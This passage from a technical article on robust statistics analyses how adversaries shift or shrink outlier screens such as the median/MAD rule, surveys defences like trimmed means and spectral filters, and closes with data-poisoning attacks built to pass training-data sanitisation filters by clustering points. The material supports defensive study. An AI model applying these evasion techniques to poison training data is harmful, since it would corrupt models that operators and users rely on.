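| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 3.05 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 1.06 | 3.26 | 0.16 |
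| 10% | 0.14 | 1.14 | 3.57 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.38 | 4.47 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.84 | 6.08 | 1.82 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 2.88 | 9.61 | 3.84 |

The last column is very nearly ε times the upper limit. The damage grows faster than ε because a larger share of corrupted values also raises the limit. Increasing contamination from 10% to 40% multiplies the damage by more than ten.

The rule flags none of the corrupted values. It also flags fewer good values than it would on clean data, because the limits are further apart. With 10% contamination, the share of good values flagged falls from 0.27% to 0.07%. An operator who monitors the number of flags would therefore see it fall during the attack.

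The screen still limits the damage, since without it the attacker could move the mean as far as they liked. But the mean of the accepted data moves more than twice as far as the median, so an analyst who only needs the centre of the data is better off reporting the median. Someone training a model usually needs the individual items, which the median can't replace. Some other estimators of the mean have smaller worst-case errors, particularly for data with many dimensions.

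A stricter cutoff helps a little. At 10% contamination, the accepted mean moves by 0.41 with a cutoff of 3.5 and by 0.27 with a cutoff of 2, but the stricter cutoff has a much higher false-alarm rate on clean data. With a cutoff of 2, the attack also moves the lower limit from −2 to −2.15 and the upper limit from 2 to 2.43, so the rule drops more low clean values than high ones, which adds to the shift.

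These figures assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the good data and the contamination fraction. Random variation in the sample matters less, because the upper limit has a standard error of roughly 0.05 in a sample of 10,000 with 10% contamination. An attacker who places the corrupted values at 3.4 to stay safely below the limit still moves the mean by 0.34.

The corrupted values would be easy to see on a graph. If the attacker spreads them evenly between 2.5 and 3.5, they outnumber the good values there by almost 20 to 1, and they still move the mean by 0.30. The median and MAD rule doesn't test for unexpected clusters, but comparing the data with a trusted sample could reveal one.

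A strong adversary can do more damage at the same ε by also choosing which good values to remove. Suppose they replace the lowest 10% of the sample with values just inside the upper limit. The MAD hardly grows, so the limit is only 3.35, but the mean of the accepted values moves by 0.51. About a third of this shift comes from the missing low values, which screening the remaining data cannot restore.

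### Shrinking the MAD

An attacker can also make the rule reject good data by putting the corrupted values at the median. The median stays at zero, but the corrupted values now fill part of the interval that must contain half the data. The MAD satisfies

(1 − ε) × [2Φ(s) − 1] + ε = 1/2

so a smaller share of the good values is enough to fill it.

| Contamination fraction | Scaled MAD | Limits at a cutoff of 3 | Good values flagged |
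|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | ±3.00 | 0.27% |
| 10% | 0.87 | ±2.62 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.72 | ±2.17 | 3.0% |
| 30% | 0.54 | ±1.63 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.31 | ±0.94 | 35% |

This attack is deliberate swamping. The corrupted values have robust z-scores of zero, so the rule treats them as the most typical values in the data. The attack has little effect at 10% contamination, but at 40% it causes the rule to remove about a third of the good values.

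Statisticians call an upward bias in an estimate of spread "explosion" and a downward bias "implosion". *Robust measures of dispersion for circular data with an anomaly detection rule* (2026) finds both in estimates of the spread of directions, including a circular version of the MAD. Corrupted values in the centre of the distribution bias these estimates downwards, and the bias grows with their share of the data.

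On symmetric data, shrinking the MAD hardly affects the mean, since the rule drops about as many high values as low ones. An attacker might still do it to remove rare but important examples, or to cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the rule off. On skewed data, shrinking the MAD also shifts the mean. If the good values are exponential with a mean of 1 and ε is 20%, the upper limit at a cutoff of 3 falls from 2.83 to 2.32. The rule then flags 9.8% of good values instead of 5.9%, all of them high, and the mean of the remaining good values falls from 0.82 to 0.75.

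If corrupted values shrink the MAD, an analyst can also underestimate how far the median has moved. Huber's formula gives the worst shift in standard deviations of the good data, and an analyst who doesn't know that standard deviation might use the scaled MAD instead. Berrendero and Zamar (2001), in *Maximum Bias Curves for Robust Regression with Non-Elliptical Regressors*, give an example with 10% of the data at 0.15, just above the highest point the median can reach. The median moves by 0.1397, the most it can, but the scaled MAD falls to 0.8818. Multiplying the two gives a supposed upper bound of 0.1232, which is smaller than the actual shift.

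The corrected bound allows for the most the MAD could have shrunk. As a multiple of the scaled MAD, it is 0.159 at 10% contamination, 0.417 at 20% and 0.889 at 30%. The corresponding bounds for an analyst who knows the true standard deviation are 0.140, 0.319 and 0.566, so the gap between the two sets of bounds grows quickly with the contamination fraction ε. All of these bounds require the analyst to assume a value for ε.

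### Ties and the breakdown point

Shrinking the MAD all the way to zero normally takes corruption of about half the data. If some of the good values are identical, it takes less. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give this sample of eleven:

1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9

The eleven values have a median of 1.3 and a MAD of 0.2, so a cutoff of 3 flags none of them. If an attacker changes a value of 1.0 to 1.3, six of them are equal and the MAD is zero. The rule then flags the other five. The MAD's breakdown point for this sample is therefore 1/11. If all eleven values were different, it would be 5/11.

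Gather and Hilker (1997), in *A Note on Tyler's Modification of the MAD for the Stahel–Donoho Estimator*, give the general result. Let c be the number of times the most common value appears in a sample of n. If c is no more than half of n, the number of values an attacker must change to make the MAD zero is

n/2, rounded down, − c + 1

In a large sample, the MAD's breakdown point is about 50% minus the share of the data at the most common value. If 400 of 1,000 ratings are the same, an attacker needs to change only 101 of the others to that value to make the MAD zero.

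No estimate of spread can avoid this problem completely. Davies and Gather show that if an estimate scales with the data and is unaffected by shifts, its breakdown point can't exceed ⌊(n − c + 1)/2⌋/n. This limit is 3/11 for their sample and 30% for the ratings. The ordinary MAD's breakdown point is well below the limit in both cases.

A modified MAD can reach the bound by using a distance larger than the median distance. In the sample of eleven, the ordinary MAD is the sixth smallest distance from the median, and the modified MAD is the eighth smallest, which is 0.3. An attacker must then change three values to reduce the spread to zero. For the ratings, the modified MAD is the 700th smallest of 1,000 distances and withstands 299 changes.

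Outliers can inflate the modified MAD more easily, however, because it uses a larger distance than the median distance. An attacker can make it arbitrarily large with 301 distant values among the ratings, whereas the ordinary MAD withstands 499. The factor 1.4826 also no longer applies, because it was derived for the median distance.

Gather and Hilker wrote their note to correct an earlier version of this modification, which David Tyler proposed in 1994 for data with several dimensions. Tyler's estimator projects the data onto every possible line and computes a median and a MAD on each one. Ties arise even if no two data points are the same, because in p dimensions there is always a line on which p of the points land in the same place. Tyler's definition went too far up the list of distances, which lowered the breakdown point against distant outliers.

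Davies and Gather describe a version of the MAD that widens an interval around the median until the share of the data inside reaches (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the share at the most common value in the interval. Without ties, this is close to the ordinary MAD. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum for the scaled MAD, based on how much the good data normally vary.

### Cutoffs that follow the data

Many systems screen a continuous stream of data and keep updating their estimate of what is normal, which gives an attacker more than one chance to move the cutoff. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies attacks of this kind on a detector that learns the normal pattern of network traffic. It warns that adversaries may manipulate the traffic used for learning so that the detector misses later attacks.

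Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast such an attack can proceed. Their detector accepts any new point within a fixed distance r of its centre, which is the mean of past data, and updates the centre after each accepted point. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point that is currently too far away, and can add data but not change or delete any. The best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. This moves the centre and the edge slightly towards the target, so the next point can go a little further.

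The speed of the attack depends on how the detector treats old data. If it starts with n points and keeps everything, i attack points move the centre by at most r × ln(1 + i/n). Each new point can move the centre less than the one before, so the number of points needed grows exponentially with distance. If the detector keeps a fixed window of n points, and each new point replaces an average or random old one, the expected shift is r × i/n. With n at 1,000, moving the centre by 3r takes about 19,000 attack points if the detector keeps everything, but 3,000 if it uses a fixed window.

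Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour, which might keep the window diverse. They trained it on 250 real web requests and simulated attacks from 20 classes. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, at about half the speed predicted for replacing an average point.

These results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of it, the good points keep pulling the centre back. If the detector also keeps accepting every good point, the expected shift never exceeds r × ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. For an attacker who supplies 10% of the new data, this limit is about 11% of r.

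A shifted detector might reject good points, which weakens their pull on the centre and lets the attacker move it further. Kloft and Laskov defend against this by monitoring the false-alarm rate. If the rate rises above a set level, the operator restores an earlier safe version of the detector and temporarily stops updating it. With a maximum false-alarm rate of 1%, an attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 12% of r. This check works only if the operator can tell that the rejected points are good.

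#### Re-estimating the median and MAD

The maximum-bias curve also caps how far a gradual attack can move the limits when the median and MAD rule re-estimates them from accepted data. If an attacker supplies 10% of every window and always stays just inside the current limit, then at a cutoff of 3 the upper limit rises from 3 to about 3.57 as the first window fills, and then stops. Sending later values further out doesn't raise it again, because the median and the MAD don't depend on how far away those values are.

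The cap no longer applies if the attacker ever supplies more than half of the values in a window, for example at night when there is little other traffic. The median then lies among the attacker's values, and the attacker can move it in steps as far as they like.

The shrinking attack gains much more from re-estimation. Each time the limits tighten, the rule rejects more good values, so corrupted values make up a larger share of the next estimate. With 20% contamination, the limits settle at about ±2.05 and the rule flags 4% of good values. With 30%, successive estimates lower the upper limit from 1.63 to 1.32, 1.09, 0.82, 0.45 and finally zero. With 40%, the first screen removes so many good values that most of the remaining values are corrupted, and the second estimate of the MAD is already zero. The rule then rejects every good value and accepts only corrupted ones.

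The same thing happens if an analyst screens one dataset repeatedly, recalculating the median and the MAD after each pass. Contamination of 30% is then enough to break the rule, even though both estimates have a breakdown point of 50%. Estimating the limits from all the incoming data, including the values the rule rejected, prevents this collapse. The ordinary shrinking attack still works, but its effect doesn't build up.

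### Freezing the cutoff on trusted data

A more thorough defence is to calculate the limits once, from data the attacker could not touch, and keep them fixed. The attacker can then no longer shrink the MAD or exploit ties. They can still put values just inside the limit, but they cannot move it from 3.

| Contamination fraction | Shift of the accepted mean, limits from the screened data | Shift of the accepted mean, frozen limits |
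|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 3.84 | 1.20 |

Freezing the cutoff makes little difference when an attacker corrupts only a few values, because most of the damage comes from values that would also pass a cutoff computed from clean data. It matters much more when contamination is heavy.

The trusted sample has to be large enough. With only 100 values, random error in the scaled MAD can easily put the limit at about 3.7, which is worse than an attacker with 10% of the data could make it.

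Frozen limits also go out of date. Network traffic changes with the time of day, for example, which is why Kloft and Laskov's detector keeps updating. Limits frozen at −3 and 3 flag 2.3% of good values if the mean of the good data rises by one standard deviation, and 16% if it rises by two.

Drift also gives the attacker more room on one side. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the frozen lower limit is four standard deviations below the new mean. An attacker with 10% of the data can put corrupted values just above that limit, while the upper limit cuts off some of the high good values. Together these lower the accepted mean by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the same attacker against limits re-estimated from all the data. A drift of about half a standard deviation cancels the benefit of freezing the limits at 10% contamination, rising to slightly more than one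 standard deviation at 20%.

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. It slows the attack, but it also slows the detector's response to real changes. Their false-alarm check has a similar weakness, because genuine drift also raises the false-alarm rate and can stop the updates when they are needed. Refreshing the trusted sample regularly avoids both problems, but someone has to verify the new data without relying on the screen.

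## Trimmed means and spectral filters

Freezing the cutoff on trusted data still leaves an error of 0.30 standard deviations at 10% contamination. A better method could reduce that error but not remove it.

### The error no method can avoid

Suppose the clean data follow one of two normal distributions, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst has to work out which. If the two means are close enough, an adversary can make the two cases look identical.

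An adversary can make data from two clean distributions look the same if the distributions are close enough in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart, this distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. The adversary adds values wherever the other distribution has the higher density, until the density of all the data is (1 − ε) times the larger of the two clean densities at every point. The area under the larger density is 1 plus the total variation distance, and the total probability must be 1, so the total variation distance must be exactly ε/(1 − ε) for this construction.

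With ε at 10%, this distance is 0.111, which makes δ 0.28. The analyst sees the same data in both cases, so any estimate is at least 0.14 from the true mean in one of them, no matter how much data the analyst collects. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* uses this argument to show that the error is at least of order ε in any number of dimensions.

The median attains the bound exactly, because setting 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives Φ(δ/2) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), the same equation that determines the median's worst shift. The average of the values that pass a MAD screen does not attain it, since placing bad values just inside the limit moves that average by 0.36 at a cutoff of 3. A strong adversary replaces good values, which raises the unavoidable error at 10% contamination to 0.25, and the median attains that bound too.

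These figures depend on the clean data being normal. If the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, the adversary can shift the estimated mean further. Suppose every clean value is zero and the adversary adds points at 3.33 that make up 10% of the data. The result is identical to clean data with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 1, so the analyst can't tell whether the true mean is 0 or 0.33. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives the corresponding bound for data with a limited fourth moment, which restricts how much extreme values can contribute. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how fast each bound grows.

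| Assumption about the clean data | Unavoidable error grows like | At ε = 1% | At ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ε | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Limited fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Finite variance | √ε | 0.10 | 0.32 |

### Trimming and clipping

The trimmed mean sorts the values, discards a fixed share α from each end, and averages the rest. α has to be at least ε, the share of the data that is corrupted. If an analyst trims 5% from each end and an adversary has put 10% of the data at the top, half of the corrupted values survive, and they can be as large as the adversary likes. The analyst therefore needs an upper limit on ε before choosing α.

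Suppose ε and α are both 10% and the corrupted values are all very large. Trimming removes all of them, along with the same number of good values from the bottom. Losing those good values makes the average of the rest 0.21 too high. Trimming 20% from each end reduces the error to 0.16, but it also lowers the efficiency on clean normal data from 94% to 87%.

The trimmed mean also works under weaker assumptions. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* gives its error as order ε√log(1/ε) for data with tails no heavier than normal and order √ε for data with finite variance. Both errors are within a constant factor of the unavoidable error.

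Winsorising clips the extreme values to the nearest value that trimming would keep. It needs a wider margin than trimming because the clipped values still count toward the mean. If α and ε are both 10%, the upper limit is the largest good value, and a tenth of the data is clipped to it. With α at 20% and ε at 10%, the worst error is 0.19 and the efficiency on clean normal data is 91%.

Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, use a version with limits that come from separate data. It splits the values into two halves, finds the clipping limits from one half, and averages the clipped values of the other. The share outside the limits at each end is

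8ε + 24 log(4/δ)/M

where M is the number of values, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and log is the natural logarithm. With 10,000 values, ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the limits are roughly the 9th and 91st percentiles. The method requires ε to be below 1/16, the point at which the first term alone reaches 50% and the two limits meet at the median. It does not require the clean values to have light tails, only a finite variance. However, only half of the values enter the average, which roughly doubles its variance on clean data.

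### The median of means

The median of means randomly divides n values into k groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. It is useful for heavy-tailed data, where the ordinary mean is occasionally far from the true mean even without an adversary.

The median-of-means guarantee requires only a finite variance σ². When n samples are split into k equal groups, each group average has a standard deviation of σ√(k/n). By Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within twice that distance of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the averages can miss by more only if at least half of the group averages do, which happens with probability at most e^(−k/8). With 111 groups, the error is therefore at most about 21σ/√n, except with a probability of about one in a million. At the same level of confidence, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of about 1,000σ/√n for the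 ordinary mean.

Contamination weakens this guarantee quickly, because a single corrupted value can ruin a whole group. If 10,000 values are split into 111 groups, 56 corrupted values in different groups, less than 0.6% of the data, are enough to ruin a majority. The analyst therefore needs to know roughly how large ε is to choose the number of groups. With enough groups for a given ε, the error is of order √ε, which is the best possible rate for data with finite variance.

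At 10% contamination, the groups have to be very small, because more than half of random groups of seven would contain at least one corrupted value. Groups of five work, but an adversary can still shift the estimate by 0.46 on normal data, more than three times as far as it can shift the plain median. Smaller groups reduce this shift, but they also bring the method closer to the plain median, so it loses its advantage on skewed data.

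### Huber-type estimators

Huber's estimator limits how far any one value can move the centre. It starts at the median and measures each value's distance from the centre in scaled MADs. It then clips these distances to the range from −c to c, moves the centre by their average, and repeats these steps until the average is zero. With c at 1.345, its efficiency on clean normal data is 95%.

The analyst can run the estimator without knowing ε. On normal data with 10% contamination, the largest shift is 0.18 with the true standard deviation and 0.20 with the scaled MAD, because the corrupted values inflate the MAD and so loosen the clipping. The gap grows with ε. In simulations with 20% contamination, *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* found a bias of 0.42 with the true standard deviation and 0.50 with the scaled MAD.

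Tukey's bisquare estimator gives no weight to values beyond a certain distance. The paper proves that the estimator converges to the true centre as the sample grows, if the corrupted values also move ever further from the good ones. Convergence can be very slow. In one simulation, 20% of the data were corrupted and lay one standard deviation above the largest good value. With the scaled MAD, the bias was 0.51 in samples of 400 and still 0.39 in samples of 6,400.

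An adversary would put the values closer to the centre. If 10% of the data is about 2.6 standard deviations above the true centre, where it pulls a bisquare estimate the most, the estimate shifts by 0.21 regardless of sample size. These values have robust z-scores of about 2.2, so a cutoff of 2.5 would not flag them.

The table compares these methods in large samples. The last numerical column gives the value each method converges to on clean exponential data, whose true mean is 1.

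| Method | Worst error on normal data at ε = 10% | Efficiency on clean normal data | Result on clean exponential data | Needs ε in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.14 | 64% | 0.69 | No |
| Mean after a MAD screen, cutoff 3 | 0.36 | 97% | 0.82 | No |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 0.21 | 94% | 0.83 | Yes |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 0.16 | 87% | 0.76 | Yes |
| Winsorised mean, 20% at each end | 0.19 | 91% | 0.82 | Yes |
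| Median of means, groups of five | 0.46 | 64% | 0.93 | Yes |
| Huber's estimator with the scaled MAD | 0.20 | 95% | 0.83 | No |
| Bisquare with the scaled MAD | 0.21 | 95% | 0.79 | No |

The MAD screen is the most efficient method here on clean normal data, but only the median of means does worse under attack. Huber's estimator is two percentage points less efficient than the MAD screen but nearly halves the worst error, so it is usually a better choice when the analyst only needs an average.

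The median's low efficiency matters less in a large sample. With 10,000 normal values, its standard error is only about 0.013, compared with a worst-case error of 0.14 at 10% contamination. Skewness is a bigger problem. On exponential data, the median is 0.31 below the mean even without an adversary, which is more than twice the worst-case error from 10% contamination on normal data.

### Why errors add up across dimensions

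A gradient or a list of image features has many coordinates. Applying a robust method to each one separately lets small errors add up. If the estimate is off by 0.14 in each of d coordinates, its distance from the true mean is 0.14√d, or 1.4 when d is 100.

Corrupted points can shift the mean and median without looking unusual. Suppose the clean points have 100 independent normal coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary puts 10% of the data at the point whose coordinates are all 1. Each corrupted point has a robust z-score below 1 in every coordinate. Its distance from the true centre is 10, which is typical of clean points, so it passes checks on its individual coordinates and its distance. Together, the corrupted points shift the mean by a distance of 1.0. They shift the median by 0.14 in each coordinate, which is a distance of 1.4.

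Lowering the cutoff is impractical because a cutoff of 3 applied to each of 100 coordinates would already flag 24% of the clean points in at least one coordinate.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can be computed quickly, but its error also grows with √d. In this example, it moves by about 1.1. The Tukey median's error remains of order ε in any number of dimensions because it is defined using the data's projections onto every direction, including the diagonal along which the corrupted points stand out. However, computing it exactly is NP-hard, and no known algorithm can do so in a reasonable time when there are many dimensions.

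### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to find the important directions without checking them all. Its spectral filter works because corrupted points cannot shift the mean much without also increasing the variance. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the mean by s in some direction, those points must lie on average about s/ε from the true mean in that direction, which adds at least s²/ε to the variance. For example, shifting the mean by 0.5 with 10% of the data adds at least 2.5 to a variance that should be 1.

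The filter relies on knowing the covariance matrix of the clean data, which describes their variance in every direction. If the matrix is known, the analyst can rescale the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Remove points that are so far from the rest that they are obviously corrupted.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
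3. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure each point's distance from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a normal distribution would allow.
5. Remove the points beyond that distance and return to step 2.

In the example with 100 coordinates, the variance is 9.9 along the diagonal and 0.9 in every perpendicular direction, so the filter selects the diagonal. The mean has moved to 1 along the diagonal and the corrupted points are at 10, so they lie 9 from the mean.

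The filter looks for a value T such that the share of points beyond T plus a margin is larger than a limit based on the normal tail. The margin is 3√(ελ), where λ is the excess variance, and it is included because the corrupted points have also moved the mean. Here λ is 8.9 and the margin is 2.8. With T at 4, the cutoff is 6.8, and the limit is about 1% of the data for a 5% chance of failure. The corrupted points make up 10% of the data and all lie beyond the cutoff, so the filter removes them, along with almost no clean points. On the next pass, the variance is close to 1 in every direction, and the filter returns a mean close to zero.

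The filter doesn't have to find every corrupted point. If the adversary scatters points in random directions at the same distance as clean ones, no test can reliably identify them, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel.

An adversary can also plant a decoy by putting a few points far from the centre, on both sides, along one direction. This raises the variance in that direction without shifting the mean. The filter removes the decoy points first and finds the more harmful ones on a later pass.

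A spectral filter may also remove some good points. In the version that *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* analyses, fewer than a third of the points removed on each pass are good. Another version chooses the removal distance at random, and the survey reports that this version typically needs only a few passes on real data. Some detectors of backdoored training examples use a similar test, known as spectral signatures.

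### What the filter guarantees

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for normal data with a known covariance matrix and a small enough contaminated fraction ε, the filter's error against a strong adversary is of order ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions. At 10% contamination, the formula gives 0.15 without its constant factor.

The number of data points required grows with the dimension d and is of order d/ε², with additional logarithmic factors. For 100 dimensions and 10% contamination, d/ε² is 10,000. For a gradient with a million entries and the same contamination, it is 100 million, far more than the number of participants in any distributed training run.

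The filter needs this much data because the largest variance in a sample is partly due to chance. In n clean data points with d dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the most variable direction has a sample variance of about (1 + √(d/n))². With 100 dimensions, this is 1.21 for 10,000 points, 1.73 for 1,000 points and 4 for 100 points. With only 100 points, an adversary could add a lot of variance before the result looked unusual.

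Lai and colleagues independently published another solution in the same year. Their algorithm removes points that are too far from the coordinate-wise median and ranks the directions by variance. The ordinary mean is accurate in the half with the lowest variance, because the remaining corrupted points cannot make the variance large in more than half of the directions. The algorithm keeps that part of the mean and repeats these steps on the other half until only one direction is left, where it uses the median.

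For normal data with equal variance in every direction, the method's error is of order ε√log d. The factor √log d is 2.1 for 100 dimensions and 3.7 for a million, compared with 10 and 1,000 for √d. The guarantee is weaker than the filter's for normal data, but a version of it also covers distributions with a limited fourth moment. The researchers report that an implementation took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

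### When the covariance or ε is unknown

Real features rarely have the same variance in every direction. If the analyst assumes they do, the filter may remove good points simply because they lie far from the center in a direction with high variance.

One solution is to assume only that the variance in every direction is below some limit σ². A variant of the filter then achieves an error of order σ√ε, which is the best possible under that assumption but larger than the error for normal data with a known covariance.

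Another approach is to estimate the covariance robustly. For normal data, Diakonikolas and colleagues first pair up the points, subtract one point in each pair from the other and divide by √2. This removes the unknown mean but preserves the covariance. It also doubles the contamination fraction, since a pair is corrupted if either point is. They then estimate the covariance from the differences, use it to rescale the original points and estimate the mean. The number of points required rises to order d²/ε², about 100 times as many for 100 dimensions.

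The algorithm also uses ε to decide when to stop and which points to remove. If ε is unknown, the analyst can run the algorithm for a range of guesses, each a fixed percentage larger than the last, and hold a tournament between the resulting distributions. To compare distributions P and Q, the analyst finds the region where P has the higher density and counts the share of the data inside it. If that share is much higher than the region's probability under Q, the analyst eliminates Q. The winner's error is at most a constant factor larger than if the analyst had known ε.

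The tournament selects a good estimate but does not measure ε. An adversary's points can look exactly like clean ones, and then it is impossible to tell from the data how many there are.

### Confidence intervals under contamination

The usual confidence interval can be invalid even when the worst-case error is small. For 10,000 normal values, the 95% interval around the median extends about 0.025 either way. If an adversary controls 10% of the data and shifts the median by 0.14, the interval misses the true mean by a wide margin. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the shift. For a valid interval, the analyst must widen it by the worst possible shift, which requires an upper limit on ε.

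*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) finds a related problem with the bisquare estimator. Corrupted values that are too far away to shift the estimate still inflate the MAD. The width of a correct interval depends on the amount of inflation, which the analyst doesn't know.

The paper suggests least trimmed squares as an alternative. This method returns the mean of the subset of h values with the smallest variance. The usual confidence interval is valid in large samples if the clean values are normal, all the corrupted values lie outside the range of the clean ones, and h equals the number of clean values. Choosing h too small makes the estimate less efficient. With h at about half of a clean normal sample, its efficiency is only 7%.

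When h is unknown, the researchers estimate it by testing whether the chosen values look normal. In simulations with 400 normal values, 20% of them corrupted, the bias was at most 0.002, compared with 0.50 for Huber's estimator. They had not yet proved that the confidence interval remains valid when they estimate h this way.

These results depend heavily on where the corrupted values are. In the simulations, every corrupted value was at least one standard deviation above the largest good value. Least trimmed squares can find such a gap, but an adversary need not leave one. At 20% contamination, the unavoidable error for normal data is 0.32 for any method, including least trimmed squares.

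## Poisoned training examples that pass an outlier filter

The estimators in the previous section return an average, but someone training a classifier needs the examples themselves. The usual protection is data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious examples before training. Most versions follow the same steps:

1. Fit a score to the whole dataset, good and poisoned examples together. A typical score is an example's distance from the average of its class.
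2. Set a limit on the score, such as a robust z-score of 3 or the top 5% of each class.
3. Discard every example beyond the limit.
4. Train the model on the rest.

An attacker who contributes training examples can influence both the filter's threshold and, through the examples that pass, the model itself. The damage is harder to calculate than the damage to an average, because it consists of mistakes the model later makes on other data.

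### Attacks designed without a filter in mind

Early researchers treated poisoning as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses examples that maximise the error of the classifier the defender trains. They restricted only the range of values each feature could take. In a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, a mislabelled example has more influence on the weights the further away it lies, so the attacker's chosen examples tend to lie at the edge of the allowed range.

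In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) found that such examples are easy to catch. They fitted an outlier detector for each class on trusted data and discarded new examples whose outlier scores exceeded a high percentile of the trusted examples' scores. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s from the MNIST dataset, poisoning 20% of the training data raised the classifier's error from 3.7% to 39.1%. Filtering by distance to the nearest of 20 trusted examples reduced the error to 7.0%.

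However, the detectors for the digits used 800 trusted examples, as many as the classifier's separate training set. A defender with that much trusted data could train the classifier on it instead.

Paudice and colleagues also tested a cruder attack that flips the labels of randomly chosen examples and leaves their features unchanged. The table gives the results on a spam dataset with 20% poison.

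| Attack | Error without a filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Optimised examples | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Random label flips | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The optimised attack does more damage without a filter and much less with one. Paudice and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an attack's strength and its detectability. Moving an example further out gives it more influence but also makes it easier to detect. Mislabelled genuine emails usually lie closer to the other emails with their new label, so the filter misses more of them.

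None of these attackers took the filter into account, so the results show only that sanitisation removes poisoned examples that were not designed to pass it. An attacker who knows the filter's limit can look for the most harmful examples within it.

### A bound on the worst attack

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much harm any attack could do while passing a given filter. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of good ones. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it fits an example, and it is never negative. For any model, therefore,

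average loss on good data ≤ average loss on good data + ε × average loss on poisoned data

The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, the quantity that training minimises. Each set of poison that the filter accepts gives a minimum value of this quantity, and the attacker cannot raise the loss on good data above the largest of these minimums.

That largest value is hard to find in general, because the model changes whenever the poison does. If the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, one can swap the order of the two optimisations. The task is then to find the model that minimises its loss on the good data plus ε times its loss on the worst point the filter accepts. An ordinary descent method can do this by repeatedly finding the worst accepted point for the current model and adjusting the model slightly.

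The result is an upper bound on the average loss under any attack that passes the filter. The worst points found while computing the bound also form an actual attack. Comparing the loss it causes with the bound shows how much the bound overstates the danger. The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to predict test loss, and that removing the good examples the filter rejects has little effect.

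With 3% poisoned data, the handwritten 1s and 7s and the Dogfish photographs of dogs and fish, two of the four datasets tested, were resilient even with a simple filter. On the IMDB film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative, the candidate attack raised test error from 12% to 23%.

These guarantees hold only if the attacker cannot move the filter's limits. When the defender fitted the filter to the poisoned data and the attacker could add 30% poison, an attack that moved the class averages raised the error on the handwritten digits by 39 percentage points.

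### Putting the filter into the attack

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) looked for attacks that would succeed whichever of five common filters the defender used. Each filter discards the most anomalous 5% of each class.

| Filter | Score | How the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance from the class average | The attacker keeps every point inside the limit |
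| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line joining the two class averages | The attacker keeps every point inside the limit |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data | Clustering, plus a constraint in two of the attacks |
| SVD | The part of an example that lies outside the main directions of the data | Clustering |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth nearest neighbour | Clustering |

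The attacker's problem is to choose the poisoned points so that

- the model's loss on the test set is as large as possible,
- every poisoned point lies inside the filter's limits, and
- the model is the one that minimises the training loss on the good and poisoned data together.

This version assumes that the filter discards no good examples. It also uses the loss instead of the error rate, because the loss changes smoothly.

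#### Why clustering works

A point with five close neighbours passes the nearest-neighbour filter, even if the group is far from the good data. A cluster also influences the model used by the loss filter and the directions used by the SVD filter more than an isolated point does, so both filters tend to adapt to the cluster.

Attackers can cluster their poisoned points without weakening the attack against some linear classifiers. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one for each label, can do as much as any larger number of distinct points. The reason is easiest to see for the support vector machine, the main classifier in their experiments. Its loss on an example with features x and label y (1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − y × θ·x), where θ is the list of weights. When the loss is positive, the example shifts the weights in the direction y × x. Poisoned points with the same label therefore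 shift the weights exactly as much as the same number of copies of their average. If the region the filter accepts is convex, meaning it contains the average of any points inside it, the average also passes the filter.

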